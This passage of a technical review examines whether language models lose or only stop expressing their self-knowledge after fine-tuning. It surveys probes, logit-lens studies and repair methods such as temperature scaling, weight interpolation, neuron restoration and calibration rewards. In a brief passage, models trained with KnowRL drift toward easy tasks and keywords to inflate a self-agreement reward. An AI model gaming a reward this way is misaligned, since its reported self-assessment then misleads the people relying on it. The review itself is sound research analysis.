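Developers don't seem to routinely retest models after each training step either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports that gave no calibration scores. Their review dates from about May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models, and developers may run tests they don't publish.

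Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. For multiple-choice, short-answer, maths and coding tests, this would take little extra work, because developers already mark the answers and only need to record the model's confidence in each one. For long free text, researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as a right answer or as the model's confidence in it.

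## Whether the signal is lost or only unexpressed

A model that scores badly after training may no longer represent the difference between what it knows and what it doesn't, or it may still represent that difference internally but not show it in its answers and confidence. The two cases look the same from outside, so a support assistant that gets a return period wrong with a confidence of 0.97 could be in either state. A hidden signal of this kind is possible, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues detected injected concepts in a model's late layers even when the model denied noticing them.

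If the signal is still there, the team may only need a short training run to make the model express it, or a probe to read it directly. If the signal is gone, a short training run can teach the model to say "I don't know" more often, but not on the right questions. The team then has to return to an earlier version, retrain more extensively, or get confidence estimates from another source.

### Three diagnostic tests

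One test is to train a probe on the tuned model and measure its AUROC on new questions. A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learns from an answer key, so it can rely on anything that correlates with wrong answers, such as rare names in the question.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the question helps to rule out the possibility that the probe is only detecting wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on prompts where harmless requests also contained alarming words. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model.

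Training can also change activations in ways that a new probe detects. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes distinguished honest from dishonest conditions much better after fine-tuning on wrong answers, with AUROC up by 0.162 to 0.275 across five models. The paper warns that the probes may partly be detecting the fine-tuning itself.

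Applying a probe from the original model to the tuned one avoids this problem, because that probe was not trained on the tuned model. Its score is w·h + b, where h is the activations, and w and b are learned from the original model and kept fixed. The probe can work only if the tuned model still stores the signal in roughly the same direction, so success is good evidence that tuning preserved the signal. Failure is harder to interpret, because the signal may have moved to a direction that only a new probe would find.

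The remaining test is to train the tuned model on a few honest answers and see how quickly its honesty returns. Fast recovery suggests the model still had its self-knowledge. But a model can also quickly learn to refuse more questions of every kind, which requires no self-knowledge. The team should therefore check whether refusals rise more on questions the model can't answer than on those it can.

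### Recovery after 60 updates

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, which made it much more likely to invent answers. Probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, whether they were trained on the tuned model or the original. The tuned model's honesty recovered substantially after only 60 training updates on examples that included "I don't know" answers. They conclude that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to express its self-knowledge but leaves the self-knowledge intact.

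The model that Shi and colleagues call the base is a finished assistant, which its developer had already trained to decline some questions. The 60 updates may have restored that behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether a base model's calibration survives its first fine-tuning.

The probes and the recovery test also used FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions have false premises. General knowledge about cows is enough to see what is wrong with "How many eggs does a cow lay in a week?", whereas a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace has nothing wrong with it, and the model has to detect that it lacks the answer. A signal for false premises could easily survive training that destroyed the signal for missing facts.

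The recovery is less impressive when we consider both answerable and unanswerable questions. The table compares the tuned model with the same model after the full run of honesty training. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

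| Test | F1, before → after | Refusal gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 → 68.6 | 23.3 → 20.9 |
| NEC (non-existent concepts) | 35.5 → 68.3 | 13.8 → 8.9 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 → 71.2 | 17.1 → 32.5 |
| KUQ | 68.5 → 80.4 | 50.1 → 53.8 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 → 64.5 | 51.1 → 50.8 |

On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refused everything would have an F1 of 66.7. If FalseQA is balanced like this, the figures imply that refusals rose from 50% to 86% on unanswerable questions and from 26% to 65% on answerable ones. The model refused much more often but was hardly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The gap between the two refusal rates widened a lot only on RefuNQ.

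Shi and colleagues' remedy, which restores selected neurons to their original values, widened the average gap. But it puts back part of the original model, so it can't show that the tuned model still had the signal. They also report no control model that had never learned to refuse. If such a model also became honest after 60 updates, the speed of recovery would be little evidence of what fine-tuning had preserved.

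### Probes on real base models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their post-trained versions. They gave each model simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and subtracted its average activations on false statements from those on true ones. The resulting truthfulness direction was very similar before and after post-training. The base model's direction also steered the tuned model's true-or-false judgements, so the tuned model evidently uses a similar direction.

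The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change, and the base model's version worked poorly in the tuned model. This fits the idea that post-training preserves knowledge and changes how the model uses it. But judging an easy statement that someone else wrote is very different from noticing that one's own answer is a guess.

Tsatsos's results show that a probe can still work after the activations change considerably. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to instruction-tuned and distilled successors. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the first set of prompts. Geometry explains most of this. If a direction rotates by an angle θ, a fixed probe still captures cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 87% at 30 degrees. In the distilled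 models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. These probes measured harmfulness rather than self-knowledge, so the same test needs repeating with right and wrong answers.

### A probe against stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a large gap between what reasoning models state and what a probe can detect. They asked Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B factual questions and had them reason, answer and give a confidence from 1 to 100. Their probe used the activations just after the reasoning and before the answer. They trained it only on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence across four datasets. These are the results for Qwen:

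| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The ratio overstates the probe's advantage, because only the probe was trained on known answers. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA answers to rescale Qwen's stated confidence, its ECE on that dataset fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. But on the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on NQ-open. Rescaling can't produce that improvement, so the activations contained information that was missing from the stated confidence.

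Most of this information concerns the question rather than the particular answer. When the probe had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. It also failed on consistent mistakes. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 0.67 of being correct.

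Xi and colleagues' results show that finished models contain information they don't express. But the study didn't compare the probe's signal before and after training, so the base models might have had a stronger signal, or might have expressed it just as badly.

### Evidence that the signal is gone

Huang and colleagues argue that a tuned model shows no early internal sign of a confident error. They used the logit lens to compare 500 confident errors with 500 confident right answers, layer by layer, in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. In both groups, the leading token had almost no advantage over the others until about layer 26 of 32, then pulled far ahead. The model settled on its first token at layer 28.4 on average for errors and 27.3 for right answers.

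The similarity partly results from how the answers were selected. Every answer in both groups had a final confidence of at least 0.95, so the leading token had to end up far ahead.

The logit lens can also miss a signal that is present in the activations. Apart from a normalization step, it scores each token by the dot product u·h of the token's output vector u and the activations h, so it detects only what affects these scores. Suppose h has three numbers, and the output vectors for "Regina" and "Saskatoon" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the third number is 1 when the model knows the answer and −1 when it is guessing, that number doesn't affect either city's score, but a probe that uses it can separate the two cases perfectly.

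Huang and colleagues' own probes, trained on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors, suggest that something like this happens. In Mistral-7B after ten epochs of ordinary DPO, the probes' AUROC was 0.735 at layer 8, 0.774 at layer 16 and 0.804 at layer 31. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no early warning.

Some of the probes' success may come from the choice of questions. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, 72% of the confident errors came from PopQA, compared with 50% of the confident right answers. Knowing only which dataset a question came from would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.61. A text-only classifier would show how much of the probes' remaining success comes from the wording.

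The probe results also include a model labelled "base", which scored almost the same (0.739 to 0.809). But the pretrained Mistral made only 97 high-confidence errors in the paper's main comparison, far fewer than the 2,000 the probe needed, so the similar scores are doubtful evidence that the signal survived all of post-training.

Huang and colleagues' other evidence comes from repeated sampling. With ten samples at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's confident errors recurred. We should expect this from the way they chose the errors. If the token probabilities in a three-token answer have a geometric mean of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.86, so the model will usually repeat it. A model that represents its doubt without expressing it would repeat the error too, so recurrence can't distinguish a lost signal from an unexpressed one.

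They also report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. They don't say which questions produced these two figures. Their closest detailed result is an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, using agreement among ten samples and counting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The samples nearly always agree on such answers, so agreement can do little to separate right from wrong. If the 0.51 comes from the same selection and the 0.78 from a wider set of questions, much of the drop is due to the choice of questions.

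Even among these near-certain answers, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen. Some of the signal therefore remained in the output probabilities, where sampling couldn't show it.

### Missing facts and false associations

The two sides may partly be describing different errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between errors a model makes because it has learned little about the subject and errors it makes because of a strong but misleading association. For example, a model whose training data often places Barack Obama's name next to "Chicago" may answer that he was born there, and internally this error resembles recalling a fact.

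To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did on average for right answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.86–0.93 | 0.48–0.69 |
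| Refused after training to refuse that kind | 82% | 33% |

The sorting rule makes associated errors resemble right answers in one respect, so the rule produces some of the difference in detection. But the refusal results support the same conclusion. The model learned to refuse when it had little information about the subject, and mostly failed to refuse when it was following a false association.

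Most errors in this experiment were therefore detectable from inside the model. Associated errors made up only 16% of the total, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, which customers are more likely to ask about. The model may never have had a signal for associated errors that it could lose or fail to express.

Errors selected for high confidence probably include many associated errors. Huang and colleagues categorized 500 confident errors and found that about 91% replaced the correct answer with something closely related, more typical or from the same period, such as Ian Fleming in place of John le Carré. The two kinds of error don't overlap completely, because the confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, while Cheang and colleagues found associated errors mostly on popular ones.

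Overall, the evidence suggests that the signal is unexpressed rather than lost when the model lacks a fact. The evidence for this is much weaker for confident false associations, although Huang and colleagues' probes suggest that even those aren't entirely hidden.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would follow one model through a single training step, starting from a real base model, and ask about missing facts instead of false premises. It should use only questions to which both versions give the same answer. The researchers would then measure the AUROC of output confidence and of both probes, with a text-only classifier for comparison. If output confidence gets worse at ranking the answers, the probes would help to explain why:

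| Probe from the base model, applied to the tuned one | New probe on the tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Still accurate | The signal is there but unexpressed |
| Less accurate | Still accurate | The signal has moved, or the new probe has found a substitute |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | The signal is weaker, or a simple probe can no longer read it |

To test whether the model can use the signal, researchers should shift its activations along the probe's direction and see whether its confidence changes more than after an equally large shift in a random direction. They should also train the model briefly on honest answers about one subject and test it on another, with a control run that uses the same answers but shuffles the "I don't know" labels among the questions. If both runs increase refusals but only the correctly labelled one improves the ranking,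 the model has learned more than a habit of refusing. Running the same training on a model that never had the signal would show whether the recovery was unusually fast.

The Tülu 3 models, whose high-confidence errors increased at every stage, would suit this experiment. The researchers should score associated and unassociated errors separately, since an average could hide a signal that survives for one kind and never existed for the other.

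## Restoring calibration

Methods for restoring calibration range from changing how a team converts a model's outputs into confidence scores, which takes the least compute, to retraining the model, which takes the most. Changing the conversion leaves the model's weights alone and is often enough, because post-training frequently makes confidence too high without much harming the ranking of answers.

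### Temperature scaling

A model gives each option a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the conversion:

p(option i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three options score 4, 2 and 0. With T = 1, which changes nothing, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With T = 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The team chooses the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers. A few hundred questions are usually enough, because T is the only number to fit.

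Dividing the logits by T never changes which option is most probable. With only two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, two questions can occasionally swap places, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. But scaling adds no information about which answers are right, so it can't repair a lost ranking.

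Temperature scaling can correct the overall level of confidence very effectively. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.526 to 0.091 on SQuAD, another question-answering set. But T depends on how accurate the model is on the questions used to fit it. When they fitted T on one dataset and applied it to another, ECE was 0.089 higher on average. If a model is equally confident on two subjects but gets 70% right on one and 30% on the other, no single T can calibrate it on both.

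### Using the base model as a reference

A team without marked answers may still have the base model, which is often better calibrated. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the tuned model writes the answer, and the base model then processes the question and that answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's n tokens:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ P_base(token | question, earlier tokens)

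Customers still get the tuned model's answer, but the team has to run a second model. The other version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids running a second model by using a linear map to estimate the base model's last-layer activations from the tuned model's. The base model's output layer then turns the estimate into probabilities. Training the map requires questions but no answers. The table gives the average ECE over five datasets.

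| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling, with labels | Base model scores the answer | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.328 | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.441 | 0.123 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| Olmo2-7B-Instruct | 0.342 | 0.080 | 0.135 | 0.158 |

Both versions remove about half of the error, but temperature scaling removes more. Tan and colleagues argue that BaseCal-Proj transfers better because its ECE hardly changed on unfamiliar datasets, but its ECE was higher to begin with. On the four open-ended datasets, Llama's average ECE was 0.063 with a temperature fitted on the same dataset, and would be roughly 0.15 with one fitted on a different dataset. With BaseCal-Proj, the average ECE was 0.20.

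BaseCal worked best on TriviaQA, where Llama's ECE fell to 0.031. On the other open-ended datasets, its ECE was still 0.19 to 0.30. Averaging token probabilities may be part of the reason. If the base model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 10% and the other two 95% each, the average is 67%, although the whole name has a probability of 9%.

The base model is also a poor reference for anything the tuned model learned during fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a model on a new product, the base model will tend to give low confidence to correct answers about that product.

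BaseCal-Proj recovered much of the base model's calibration by applying a linear map to the tuned model's activations, which suggests that the information was still there after post-training.

### Mixing the two sets of weights

A team with both models can also blend them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, combined the weights of base and instruction-tuned models:

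θ(λ) = (1 − λ) × θ_base + λ × θ_instruct

Their main results use a version that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two versions performed nearly identically. Blending requires no training, labels or graphics processor. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

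| λ | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| 0.3 | 51.4% | 0.156 | 40.7% | 43.8% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.7 | 51.0% | 0.284 | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| 1 (instruct) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% | 63.1% |

Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a default. This halves ECE and gives the best accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but the model then follows far fewer instructions, which would make it unsuitable as an assistant. A value of 0.9 looks more useful because it removes over a quarter of the calibration error and lowers the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 3 points. At 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B did even better on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074 and its accuracy stayed about the same.

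Blending weakens safety training much more. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, Gemma-3-12B's safety score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues write that no blend is less safe than the public base model, but Qwen's base model scored 60.3, slightly better than any of its blends. A company that blends its model this way would have to repeat its safety tests and might have to repeat some safety training.

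No AUROC is reported, so it is unclear whether blending also improves the ranking of answers. Blending can't be used on a model whose weights are secret.

### Restoring selected neurons

Shi and colleagues propose honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR) for a model that, after fine-tuning, no longer declines questions it can't answer. HCNR restores only a few of the original weights.

The method first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task, using the average squared gradient of the loss on a small set of examples of each. It then gives each neuron a priority:

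priority = s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task)

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5, while one that scores 4 for both has a priority of 0, because restoring it could undo the fine-tuning. The method resets the high-priority neurons in the layers that fine-tuning changed most to their old values. The restored neurons no longer fit the neurons around them, so the last step adjusts them to bring the layer's outputs on the honesty examples closer to the original model's.

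Shi and colleagues report that this recovered 33% of the lost honesty, with less than a tenth of the data that other methods used. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on HotpotQA, the average gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 31 to 43 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. The best competing method, a form of preference tuning, reached a gap of 40 points with 29.6% accuracy.

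Results didn't improve on questions with false premises, where the gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points. The tests count only refusals, so they don't show whether the model's confidence in the answers it gives became more accurate. HCNR also can't restore honesty that the original model lacked.

### Teaching a model to state its probe's confidence

If a probe ranks answers well and the model's stated confidence doesn't, a team can use the probe instead, but a customer who sees only text can't. Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), from Xi and colleagues, trains the model to state the probe's number as its own confidence.

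The reasoning model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores every attempt. The method then replaces the confidence stated in each text with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the method changed the confidence to 66, both in the reasoning and at the end, but kept the wrong answer. Another model discards texts whose wording no longer suits the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model of the same family on the remaining texts.

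For Qwen3-14B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other datasets. Giving all attempts at a question the same average score reduced ECE on those three datasets further, to 0.099. Training on the same kind of text without changing the numbers barely helped, so the improvement came mainly from the new numbers.

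The probe had an average ECE of 0.056 on those three datasets, so about half of the remaining error arose when the model learned to imitate it. The trained model is also unlikely to identify which of its attempts at a question are wrong, because the probe it imitates does this poorly.

The method is also demanding. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 questions with known answers. Because they fine-tune the base model, the resulting model has only the assistant skills it learns from the training texts. They tested it on factual and multiple-choice questions, so a team using the method would need to check its performance on other tasks.

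### Rewarding accurate confidence

Bayesian adapters, capped DPO, PPO-M, PPO-C and CaOPD all build calibration into training. So does RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed for models that reason and then state a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

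The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward rises until q = p and then falls. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50%, and 0.40 for stating 100%.

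The reward also favors the model's best answer. With q = p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p. The Brier term alone would not do this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability can cause the same problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

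*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) derives the same result for a weighted version of the reward, but cautions that the reward creates an incentive for calibration without guaranteeing it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on a version of HotpotQA in which some of the necessary paragraphs were missing.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
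|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both the level and the ranking of the model's stated confidence. But an ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still too high for users to rely on that confidence. Responses also became 2.7 times as long, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Leaving the analysis out at test time removed most of the extra length and raised ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.09.

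A separate classifier is a serious alternative to RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correct answers. On maths problems, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. It did worse on unfamiliar datasets, and the approach requires running two large models.

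### Do calibration rewards cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR, but other teams that tested it found a loss. Zhang and colleagues compared RLCR with GRPO in their study of self-distillation.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, reward for right answers only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
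| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, science | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% |

The choice of dataset doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also used HotpotQA, with three models. It reports that accuracy rose by 32.1% relative to the starting models with the ordinary reward but by only 20.8% with RLCR. AUROC fell by 8.5%, whereas Damani and colleagues saw it rise.

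Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that accuracy and calibration inevitably conflict when one reward covers both. They offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, the change that raises accuracy fastest makes calibration worse. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it works out the effect on calibration. Suppose a training step turns 10% of responses from wrong to right, and right and wrong responses each keep their usual confidence. Accuracy then rises by 10 points and average confidence by at most 10, so the gap between them can't widen. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the two goals conflict, although they may still do so in practice.

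The reward formula suggests one way this could happen. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little by solving them. If this is the cause, RLCR should lose the most accuracy on tasks where the model initially fails. None of these studies tests that directly.

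Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding the reasoning for correctness and the confidence statement for calibration, with each reward affecting only its own tokens. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was about as accurate as with GRPO and 4.3 points more accurate than with RLCR. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

All the teams that found a loss of accuracy with RLCR were promoting a rival method, and Damani and colleagues were promoting RLCR, so a neutral comparison would be valuable. For now, a team can expect RLCR to lower accuracy by between 0 and 9 points, and separate rewards look like the safer choice.

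### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

RLCR needs an answer key or an automatic checker. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to do without either. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a task judged feasible six times and infeasible twice gives a reward of 0.75.

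After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's judgements matched its own labels 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%, a relative gain of 28% that the paper uses as its headline figure. On SelfAware, a public set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 62.2 to 68.3.

These results are modest, since a model that called every question unanswerable would probably score 66.7 on this balanced test. The reward also has a weakness, because a model can agree with itself perfectly by calling every task feasible. Kale and Dhami noticed their models drifting towards overly simple or complex tasks and certain keywords that made agreement easy, so they added filters to stop this. KnowRL may make a model's view of its limits more consistent without making it more accurate.

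### Choosing a repair

| What the tests found | Repair to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is too high, but the ranking is intact | Temperature scaling, or Platt scaling if one multiplier isn't enough | Output probabilities and a few hundred marked answers |
| The same, but there are no marked answers | BaseCal | A base model that is calibrated on similar questions |
| Output confidence ranks badly, but a probe ranks well | The probe itself, or Probe-SD if users need a written number | Activations and marked answers; for Probe-SD, a training run |
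| The model no longer declines questions that it used to decline | HCNR | The weights from before fine-tuning and a small set of honesty examples |
| Post-training has damaged both calibration and general knowledge | Weight interpolation, starting near λ = 0.9 | Both sets of weights and new safety tests |
| Neither the outputs nor a probe ranks answers well | An earlier version of the model, or training with separate rewards for answers and confidence | A checker and a large training budget |
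| The model confidently repeats a false association | Looking the answer up in a trusted source | Documents that contain the answer |

Most of these repairs change the weights, so they can cause the same kinds of damage as any other training step. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their maths model on just 500 examples to prepare it for RLCR. ECE on unfamiliar datasets improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, which a check of calibration alone would have missed.

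The team therefore has to run the full set of tests after every repair, even if the repair is only a new temperature. The team should fit that temperature last, after merging and quantization.
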